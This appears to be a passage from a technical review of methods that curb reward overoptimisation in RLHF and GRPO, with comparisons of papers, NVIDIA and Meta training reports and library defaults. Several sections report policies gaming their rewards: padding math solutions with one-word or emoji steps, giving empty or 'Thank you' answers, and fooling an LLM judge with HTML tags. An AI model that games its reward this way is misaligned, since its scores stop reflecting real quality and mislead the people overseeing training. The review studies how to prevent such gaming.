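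Several researchers have tried to make ensembles more efficient. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers, which reached a similar gold reward under PPO to three separate models. WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models, 2024) averages the models' parameters instead of their scores, so scoring takes no more compute than with one model. WARM is the averaged reward model that finished 10 points behind the centred sigmoid in Fu and colleagues' comparison.

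*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to ensembles. It compared the variance penalty, applied to three small reward models, with a single larger reward model. The ensemble led to lower win rates in all four summarisation settings but higher ones in both instruction-following settings. In the worst case, its win rate was 6%, compared with 21% for the single model, and larger ensemble members did not help. Four of the six ensemble results come from single runs, but they show that an ensemble does not reliably beat one reward model of comparable total size.

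### Dividing one score among sentences and tokens

When the whole response gets one score, a positive advantage makes every sentence more probable, even if one in ten is false. Dividing the score among the sentences or tokens could make the update less noisy by directing it at the parts that raised the score. But annotators compared only whole responses, so the trainer has to estimate how to divide the score. A reward of 2 spread over 200 tokens averages 0.01 per token, and an estimation error of 0.02 per token would be twice that average.

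Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that the sentence is a safer unit than the token, because people judge claims and refusals rather than isolated words. Their method allocates the reward in two stages:

- **Sentences.** The trainer makes up to three variants of each sentence by deleting one word, then scores the response again with each variant. A regression summarises how the reward responds to changes in each sentence. A formula from bargaining theory converts these results into positive shares that add up to 1, and discourages very small shares.
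- **Tokens.** A small network, trained alongside the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

PPO does not receive these shares as separate rewards. Instead, they adjust the response's advantage A at each token:

A(t) = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w(t) / average w)]

Here w(t) is the token's share of the whole reward, and λ sets how much the shares affect each token's advantage. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the clip keeps the ratio between 0.5 and 2, every token's advantage stays between 0.75 and 1.5 times A.

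This limit prevents one token from dominating a response, but it does not limit A, so an extreme raw reward still produces extreme advantages. The multiplier is positive with settings like these, so the update pushes the probabilities of all tokens in a response in the same direction. The false sentence in a good response still becomes more probable, though perhaps by less than the other sentences.

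Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and compared the full method with ordinary RLHF and with each stage alone. The table shows averages over three random seeds. The early period covers steps 0 to 1,000, and the late period covers steps 5,000 to 6,000.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Sentences only | Tokens only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance, early | 0.107 | 0.270 | 0.231 | 0.248 |
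| Reward variance, late | 0.241 | 0.405 | 0.427 | 0.455 |
| Change in PPO objective between checkpoints, early | 0.0113 | 0.0013 | 0.0062 | 0.0010 |
| Change in PPO objective between checkpoints, late | 0.0111 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0072 |
| KL divergence, late | 0.0052 | 0.0062 | 0.0090 | 0.0084 |

With both stages, the objective fluctuated about a tenth as much as in ordinary RLHF early on, and about two-thirds as much later. But the variance of the reward scores was roughly twice as high, and the policy moved 60% further from the reference model. The reported standard deviations for reward variance and changes in the objective are larger than the differences between the methods, so both the smoother objective and the higher reward variance are uncertain.

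The stress tests covered the first 500 updates at learning rates of 5×10⁻⁶, 8×10⁻⁶ and 10×10⁻⁶, compared with the usual 3×10⁻⁶. Chen and colleagues report that the token-only version moved away from the reference model fastest, while the full method had lower reward variance and a smoother critic loss, though they give no figures for the critic loss. At the usual learning rate, by contrast, the full method's reward variance was slightly higher than the token-only version's in the early period. Another test used a KL coefficient of 0.1, which they call stricter, although it is lower than their default of 0.15 and should restrain the policy less.

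In the clearest failure, a single run at the highest learning rate, the training rewards of two other token-level methods fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. The two-stage method avoided this. The run supports the concern about noisy token rewards, but it does not support the claim that dividing the reward is more stable than leaving it whole.

GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method's answers in 53% of cases and those of ordinary RLHF in 36.5%. Chen and colleagues compared the policies after equal training, not at equal KL divergence, so faster learning may explain part of the lead. Giving every sentence an equal share of the reward, while keeping the token stage, still produced a win rate of 51.4% against ordinary RLHF. The extra scoring lengthened each training step from 11.7 to 21.2 seconds.

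### When rewards for reasoning steps add up

A process reward model can score every step of a math solution, often as a probability between 0 and 1 that the step is correct. Bounding each step's score does not bound their sum. Ten steps at 0.9 add up to 9, and forty add up to 36, so a policy can get a higher reward by padding its solution with correct but useless steps.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this with PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They gave a correct final answer a reward of 5, so six additional steps at 0.9 were worth more than solving the problem. The policy learned to write many short steps, some consisting of a single word or an emoji, and one such solution earned a total of 146.42. They tested two remedies. **Clipping** replaces each step's score p with

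min(p − η, 0)

where η is a chosen threshold. With η = 0.8, a step at 0.9 earns 0 and a step at 0.3 earns −0.5. Padding can no longer raise the total. The total still has no lower limit that holds for every length, however, since forty steps at 0.3 would earn −20, so clipping may encourage short solutions.

**Differencing** sets each step's reward to its own score minus the next step's score, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for the final answer. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, leaving out the final-answer reward. These add up to the first step's score, 0.9, so adding more steps would not change the total.

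PPO, however, evaluates each step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. For every step except the last, this sum equals the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer. Adding a padding step that scores 0.9 at the end of a solution can therefore still give a higher total than stopping. Clipping before differencing removes this incentive because a padding step then adds at most 0 to the total, which may help explain why the combination worked best.

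| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| With summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| With standardised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% |
| With standardised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% |
| With clipping | 30.3% |
| With differencing | 30.7% |
| With clipping and differencing | 31.4% |

The remedies prevented a severe failure, but on this model they outperformed training on correct answers alone by less than a percentage point. Gao and colleagues also tested the combination on five other models, where it outperformed training on correct answers alone in nearly every comparison.

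Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, judge a solution by its worst step instead. Forty steps at 0.9 are then worth 0.9, the same as one. To implement this with ordinary PPO code, they multiply each step's score by a weight that grows exponentially as the score falls:

weight(i) = exp(−p(i)/T) / Σ exp(−p(j)/T)

With their setting of T = 0.1, the weighted scores of the four steps above add up to 0.31, close to the minimum of 0.3. Nearly all of that reward is assigned to the worst step, so it affects that step and the ones before it but hardly any later ones.

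For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on summed step scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. Its best checkpoint averaged 48.3% (the paper prints 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%). This matched the accuracy from training on correct answers alone, and the model learned about three times as fast.

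Reward hacking still appeared around step 270, in the opposite form. The policy gave empty responses or wrote only "Thank you." A process reward model that reads from left to right can rate such a line highly because its score doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum step score also favours short solutions. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

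Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the best average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one competition test, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, but two other base models also improved, by 2 and 3 points. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards, however, training collapsed even with this mixture, within five updates of the answer checker first marking long, repetitive solutions as correct.

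### Penalising sharp peaks in the reward

Two methods from 2026 leave the scores unbounded and consider how small parameter changes would affect training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the policy's objective to

average reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely alter its reward. The reasoning is that similar responses should have similar true quality, so a narrow peak in the learned reward is probably an error. The trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to reduce the gradient's size. In one experiment, the extra computation raised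 the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

Multiplying all rewards by ten makes this penalty ten times stronger relative to the reward, the opposite of the effect on the KL penalty.

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
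| Instruction following, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, program-checked, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The instruction-following figures are win rates against reference answers, and the others are accuracies. For instruction following, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early according to its win rate, so the gains are in peak quality. The centred sigmoid did not improve peak quality in Fu and colleagues' tests. The judge in the mathematics runs gave scores from 1 to 5, but even with this bound, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty. In the smaller model's run, the policy learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Its gradient grew as the hacking began, so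 a rising gradient may be a useful warning sign.

The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly. Language models choose discrete tokens, and in mathematics changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward model can be wrong over a broad, flat region, where their penalty would not help and might do harm.

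### Discounting advantages with an uncertain sign

Ono and colleagues perturb the reward model instead of the policy. They ask how much it would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. Their method builds on Dr. GRPO, the variant that only subtracts the group mean. If h is the vector of features that the reward model's last layer receives, the smallest change to that layer's weights that can reverse the sign of advantage A is

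Δ = |A| / ‖h − group mean of h‖

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. If ε is 0.2 and a response's features lie a distance of 1 from the group mean, an advantage of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and an advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.1. The method can therefore reverse the sign of an uncertain advantage as well as shrink it.

A bound mainly compresses extreme scores, whereas this method mainly changes advantages that are small relative to their feature distance from the group mean. For example, a response with an advantage of 25 and a feature distance of 5 would keep 96% of its advantage. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not target errors in the size of a score, although these errors can also reverse the sign of an advantage by shifting the group mean.

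They tested the method in six settings with a gold model as the judge, and tuned every method by its gold win rate. Their method had the highest win rate in five of the settings. For a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model, the win rate rose from 21% with Dr. GRPO to 60%, but for a 3-billion-parameter model only from 89.9% to 91.2%. The benefit was largest when the reward model had little training data. In the experiment with the smallest model, the final gold reward was also higher than the best that Dr. GRPO reached, so stopping Dr. GRPO early could not have produced the same result.

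The method did not replace the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without the method. The study did not test a centred sigmoid, so it does not show whether limiting extreme scores and discounting uncertain signs would work better together.

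## Reports from released models and training software

Developers who release a model sometimes publish its training settings. These reports show what large training runs needed in practice, but they are weaker evidence about why a technique worked, because developers rarely repeat an expensive run and often change several settings at once.

### Longer runs with a small reward model

*Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's December 2025 report on reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, covers runs with and without a bounded reward. The team used GRPO with one gradient step per batch. Early experiments paired a 7-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of the same size, and training tended to collapse. The team tried three remedies:

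- a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001
- a sequence-level loss, which averages the loss within each response before averaging over responses (a token-level loss averages over all tokens at once, so long responses have more influence)
- reward shaping, which standardises the rewards within each group and then applies tanh

The table shows each run's best checkpoint before any collapse. The last two rows come from later runs with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different, 8-billion-parameter policy. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult prompts, and its style-controlled version corrects for features such as length and formatting.

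| Reward model and measures | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 52.6 |
| 7 billion, KL penalty and sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 53.2 |
| 7 billion, all three measures | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 48.0 | 51.2 |
| 72 billion, all three measures | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
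| 72 billion, none of them | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 65.9 | 75.0 |

With the small reward model, the best checkpoint came 200 steps later under the sequence-level loss, and another 400 steps later when reward shaping was added. Shaping raised the ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but lowered the style-controlled score by 0.8 points and AIME accuracy by 2.0 points, which is less than one problem out of 30. Each setting has only one result, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The pattern resembles what Fu and colleagues found with PPO, where the sigmoid kept the policy improving for longer but didn't raise its peak performance.

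The gap between the two ArenaHard scores also grew, from 2.1 points before shaping to 5.0 after it, which suggests that the policy used some of the additional steps to learn a style that judges score highly. In the team's separate comparison of reward models, policies trained with the 7-billion-parameter model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter model. Bounding the reward would not remove this bias toward length.

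It is also unclear how the shaping stabilised the run. As in the earlier group of eight responses, applying tanh after standardising does not restore the contrast that an outlier has removed. It does make the updates smaller. For normally distributed rewards, tanh reduces the typical advantage from 1 to about 0.63, which makes the KL penalty about 1.6 times as strong relative to the advantages. But the report's general GRPO formula also standardises rewards, and if the code applied it to the shaped rewards, it would undo this reduction.

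### Why the final recipe left the bound out

With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the run without the stabilising measures did slightly better on all four tests in the table. That run left out the KL penalty, the sequence-level loss and the shaping together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shaping. It still shows that a run with unbounded rewards and no KL penalty can work well if the reward model is good enough, although group normalisation limited each advantage in that run.

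The team concluded that the three measures are for runs that show signs of instability, and left them out of the final recipe. Final RLHF training lasted about 800 steps and raised ArenaHard scores from 71.7 to 89.9 for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 76.9 to 93.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The choice of prompts probably helped as well. The team found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often caused instability or collapse, so it drew all RLHF prompts from that data. It also excluded mathematics prompts after an early run that included them lost 2 points on AIME 2025. Both choices help prevent unreliable reward scores, whereas a bound limits their effect. Scoring each response with the larger reward model takes roughly ten times as much computation as with the 7-billion-parameter model.

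### Adding a learned score to a pass/fail check

RLHF made the models worse at following precise instructions. Their scores on IFEval, which tests this, fell by 12 to 21 points. NVIDIA's team therefore added a stage in which a program checks each response against instructions such as a word limit. On its own, the check gives full marks to a badly written summary as long as it is short enough, and in early experiments it damaged the qualities that RLHF had improved. For the models that always reason before answering, the team combined the check with the reward model:

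reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the response passes, 0 if it fails

Here z is the response's reward-model score, standardised within its group of eight. Standardised scores in a group of that size always lie between −2.65 and 2.65, so a passing response receives a reward between 1.07 and 1.93. A response that breaks an instruction, however well written, therefore always receives a lower reward than one that follows it. After this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3, while its ArenaHard score fell from 89.9 to 86.3.

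The sigmoid sets the balance between the two signals only in groups where some responses pass and others fail. If all eight pass, their rewards differ only in the sigmoid term, and GRPO's normalisation enlarges those differences to full-sized advantages, so the learned score determines the whole update.

A study of much smaller models measured what happens without such a limit. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, describe Autodesk's models for generating floor plans of apartment buildings. The reward is a weighted sum of a learned score, trained on architects' preferences, and automatic checks that each give between 0 and 1. One check covers geometry, such as whether rooms overlap, and another covers function, such as whether flats are large enough. GRPO removes the scale of the sum, but not the relative size of its parts, so an unbounded learned score can drown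 out the checks. The researchers therefore replace the raw learned score r with

tanh(r/α)

where α is a fixed number. They tested several values on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with three training runs each.

| Learned score used | Final learned score | Geometry check | Function check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 28.7 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| tanh, α = 1 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| tanh, α = 3 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
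| tanh, α = 10 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The final learned scores correspond to raw scores of about 3, 8 and 19 for the three values of α. A looser limit let the policy push the learned score higher, and at α = 10 results on the checks began to worsen. Any α from 1 to 4 worked about equally well, so α did not need careful tuning. The raw runs varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.19 on the geometry check.

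The experiment does not separate the effect of tanh's shape from its effect on the weighting between the learned score and the checks. Dividing the learned score by a constant would also have given the checks more influence, but no run tested this. The comparison uses final training rewards, so it does not show which α produces the floor plans architects would prefer.

Whether adding the learned score helped depended on the size of the model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model passed all checks at the first attempt for 79.3% of real building outlines when trained with the checks and the learned score, compared with 74.7% when trained on the checks alone. For a 0.4-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred the layouts from training on the checks alone.

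Tanh did less well in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. This 2026 paper supplements a reward for verified success with an unbounded reward for changes in an agent's beliefs. Without normalisation, the extra reward produced large, often negative updates that could overwhelm the verified reward. Tanh prevented this but removed too much useful variation, and training was again noticeably worse than with the better alternatives, which kept only positive values of the extra reward. The divisor inside tanh may matter, because tanh discards most of the information if typical values lie in its flat region.

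Standardising is another way to put rewards on a common scale. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardises two extra rewards within each batch, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to a score for response quality. Each extra reward then has a typical size of 0.1, but a single extreme value in a batch of 128 responses could contribute about 1.1.

### Penalties as deliberate outliers

NVIDIA's team also deliberately assigned extreme rewards. During RLHF, some responses to English prompts contained words in other languages. The reward model has no fixed minimum, so the team gave these responses a reward 10 below the lowest score in the batch.

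Suppose seven responses score from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, the lowest score in the batch is −3, and an eighth response mixes languages. The eighth response gets a reward of −13 and an advantage of −2.60, close to the limit for a group of eight. The other seven get advantages between 0.06 and 0.68, so the update reinforces even the worst of them. Without the eighth response, their advantages would have ranged from −1.5 to 1.5. This loss of contrast matters little if language mixing is rare. The team could have avoided most of it by using a bounded reward and giving language-mixing responses the minimum.

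Even a small penalty can have side effects. In mathematics training, the team gave correct answers a reward of 1, wrong answers 0, and responses that mixed languages −1. The same penalty harmed performance in programming, and the team suggests this was because it can reinforce wrong programs. If seven of eight responses are wrong programs and the eighth mixes languages, each wrong program gets an advantage of 0.38, so training makes it more likely. For programming, the team changed the reward for mixing languages to 0. All eight responses then earn the same reward, and the group has no effect on the policy.

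### How Llama 2 reversed a sigmoid

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an earlier recipe that removed the bound on reward scores. The developers had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with a sigmoid that kept scores between 0 and 1. They used the safety score if it was below 0.15 or the prompt was likely to provoke unsafe answers, and the helpfulness score otherwise. They then reversed the sigmoid with the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), and standardised the result before passing it to PPO.

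The logit function restores differences that the sigmoid had compressed. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their logits differ by 2.3. The developers found it important to standardise the reward's scale, both for stability and to balance the reward against the KL penalty, but they did not limit its extremes.

Meta did not publish a comparison with bounded rewards, and its recipe had other protections. It used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, limited the gradient norm to 1, and stopped training early based on results on held-out prompts. Meta also collected new comparisons and updated the reward models between rounds of RLHF. The developers saw no divergence between their reward and a more general reward model, and suspected that these updates helped. The absence of visible reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that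 unbounded rewards are safe in general.

### Defaults in training software

Many teams start from an open-source library and its default treatment of rewards. For GRPO, the usual default is to standardise rewards within each group. *GRPO Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for the TRL library, describes this default, as well as defaults of no KL penalty and one update per batch. Ratio clipping never acts with a single update, so dividing by the group's standard deviation is the main limit on how far an extreme reward can move the policy.

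TRL users can turn this division off, but Hugging Face warns that the size of the updates then depends directly on the scale of the raw rewards.

Another option subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The documentation cites research that found this more robust, and it avoids enlarging tiny differences within a group. However, it protects less against outliers. In a batch of 1,024 responses in groups of eight, one enormous reward could get an advantage of about 28, compared with 2.65 when dividing by the group's standard deviation. That reward would also shrink the advantages for every other prompt in the batch.

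Other libraries offer similar choices:

- In verl, which NVIDIA used for its 2025 models, the division stays on unless the user disables it, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.
- AReaL's *grpo series* lists settings that normalise advantages over the whole batch for both PPO and GRPO, but only subtract the group mean for Dr. GRPO. The name of an algorithm therefore does not fully specify how a library treats rewards.
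- NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* documents a function that maps rewards linearly from one interval to another and clips any that fall outside. With group normalisation, only the clipping affects the policy.

OpenRLHF, another widely used library, offers reward normalisation to stabilise training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, listed it among their PPO techniques and turned it on in their example script for a 70-billion-parameter model, but did not test its effect separately. For the current version, *Common CLI Options* lists separate settings for normalising and clipping rewards, and an example in the *RL Training Guide* turns normalisation on for a reward-model server. A team that wants a fixed limit has to set the clipping range as well. Both OpenRLHF and TRL accept custom reward functions, so a team can add a centred sigmoid.

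### Rewards with built-in limits

Many recent runs avoid unbounded scores. In the mathematics and programming stages of *Nemotron-Cascade*, an automatic checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from the language penalty. Code counts as correct only if it passes every test. A grading rubric with a fixed maximum also bounds the reward.

The team still standardises these rewards within each group. If a share p of the responses is correct, the advantages are

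√((1 − p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one

When half the responses are correct, the advantages are 1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones. When only one in eight is correct, they are 2.65 and −0.38. The single correct response gets the same advantage as an extreme outlier would, but the extra weight is useful here because the reward is reliable. If the responses are all correct or all incorrect, the advantages are zero, so the team regularly removes such problems from the training set. It reports that this made accuracy much steadier, especially late in training.

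The successor report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), relies more on checks. Its instruction-following stage no longer uses a reward model, and its programming stage keeps the strict 0 or 1 reward to avoid reward hacking. For RLHF, a large language model now compares two responses at a time, reasoning about their strengths before it scores them. It judges every pair among 16 responses to a prompt, 120 comparisons in all, and the trainer combines the results into one reward per response. This should reduce the effect of a single wrong judgement. GRPO then standardises the rewards as before.

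This RLHF stage ran for about 30 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.03, while the one in the earlier report ran for about 800 steps with no KL penalty. The team added the penalty to preserve the model's other abilities. Because the later model had already gone through several other training stages, the shorter run does not show that the new judge was less stable.

Similarity scores are also naturally bounded, but low values may carry little information. NVIDIA's team trained models to repair software without running it, rewarding patches that resembled a human-written solution. It tested setting any similarity below 0.5 to zero. With text-matching scores, this raised the share of problems solved from 41.2% to 41.6%. With scores from a language model, the share fell from 42.3% to 42.1%. The differences are tiny, but the team took them to mean that low text-matching scores were noisy, while low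 scores from the language model were still informative. It kept the language model's scores without the cut-off.

Small changes to a bounded reward can affect training if normalisation follows. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) started with a reward of about 1 for a correct answer and a length penalty of at most 0.1. They made the penalty up to 10% weaker or stronger, depending on whether a passage developed the reasoning or repeated earlier text. This changed a token's reward by no more than 0.01, yet average responses became 3% shorter at the same accuracy. Normalisation may explain part of this effect, because when all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the length penalties, and normalisation enlarges those differences.
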